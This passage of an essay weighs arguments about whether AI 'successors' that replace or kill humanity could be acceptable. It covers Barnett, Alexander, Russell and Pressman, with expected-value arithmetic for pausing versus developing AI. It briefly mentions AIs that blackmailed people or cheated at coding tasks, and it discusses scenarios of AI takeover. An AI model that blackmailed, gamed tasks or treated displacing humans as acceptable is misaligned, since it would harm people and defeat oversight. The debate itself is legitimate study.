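How much is lost by waiting depends on whose interests count. If the usable future lasts 10 billion years, a delay of 50 years wastes 1 part in 200 million of it, so a total utilitarian should be willing to wait even for a tiny improvement in the successors. But a 70-year-old who hopes that AI will cure ageing may die before the delay ends. Barnett stresses this point because people will grow old and make way for another generation even if they don't build AI. His argument is that AI might help present people live longer, which gives them no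 reason to accept an AI that would kill them.

Alexander can imagine a successor he would accept. In his optimistic story, AIs and humans live together in peace, some merge, and the AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while most humans stay behind. The settlers' art may be as incomprehensible to us as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would be to a caveman, but it is still art, and they remember their human ancestors fondly. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious paperclip maximizer kills everyone and erases every record of them. He expects the default to fall somewhere in between.

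He would want a successor to be conscious, to consist of separate individuals, and to keep some interest in art, science and philosophy. AIs won't necessarily have any of these traits. Human music, for instance, seems to be a side effect of how our brains work, and ruthlessly optimizing an AI for one goal might remove anything similar.

Alexander doesn't expect humans to avoid the problem by merging with AI. He compares merging to implanting swords in people's arms, which surgeons could have done but which was always a terrible idea. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters teamed with chess programs could beat programs alone, but the human now adds nothing. Alexander thinks the human part of a merger would probably be a handicap by the time merging becomes possible.

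He concludes that making a successor people could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one they could trust to decide humanity's fate. The analogy with evolution can't replace that work, because it doesn't show which AIs would have the traits he wants or which would leave people unharmed.

### Human-like successors

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on parables and a comparison with evolution instead of experimental evidence. Like Pope, they think gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime than like natural selection. They expect an AI's values to follow its training much as a person's values follow their upbringing. Someone who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very likely think so too.

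As evidence of alien drives, the book's online material lists AIs that blackmailed people, cheated at coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognizably human failings. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

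Their conclusion is about which AIs are acceptable to create, and people can accept a powerful newcomer without letting it replace everyone else. A commenter pointed out that a single human who became superintelligent could also be very dangerous, since most people have selfish wishes that others don't share.

In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the related point that language models are likely to acquire human goals, and pursue them on their own account, because they learn to imitate people, who have goals. A model that learned to want money or influence for itself this way might be a more sympathetic successor than a paperclip maximizer, but it would compete with us for the same things.

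In 2025 John David Pressman, who writes about language models, estimated that an AI successor that learned from human culture and had roughly human-like drives could realize perhaps 70 percent of the future's potential value. He still says that deliberately building a species to kill humanity would be an atrocity. But he now doubts that the first highly capable AIs will be paperclip maximizers, partly because different networks tend to learn similar representations of the same world.

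Pressman compares two buttons. One pauses AI for 30 years, with a 15 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills 95 percent of people and permanently ends industrial civilization. The other develops AI, with a 10 percent chance that a successor species kills everyone and settles the universe. If a good human future is worth 1, the successor's future 0.7, and the aftermath of the war about 0, then the pause is worth 0.85 and AI is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. Pressman would choose AI, but says he would choose the pause if the AI that might kill everyone were a paperclip maximizer.

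His own numbers don't support that last choice. Even if the successor were worthless, AI would be worth 0.9, which is more than 0.85. AI also kills fewer people in expectation, 10 percent of humanity compared with about 14 percent. AI comes out ahead almost entirely because he assumes that a pause is so dangerous.

If the pause instead carries a 5 percent risk of the same war, it is worth 0.95. Developing AI is then worth more than pausing with Pressman's successor (0.97) and less with a paperclip maximizer (0.9), so the value of the AIs' lives now decides which future looks better. But developing AI would kill about twice as many people in expectation as pausing, and anyone who still preferred it would be accepting those deaths partly for the sake of the successors.
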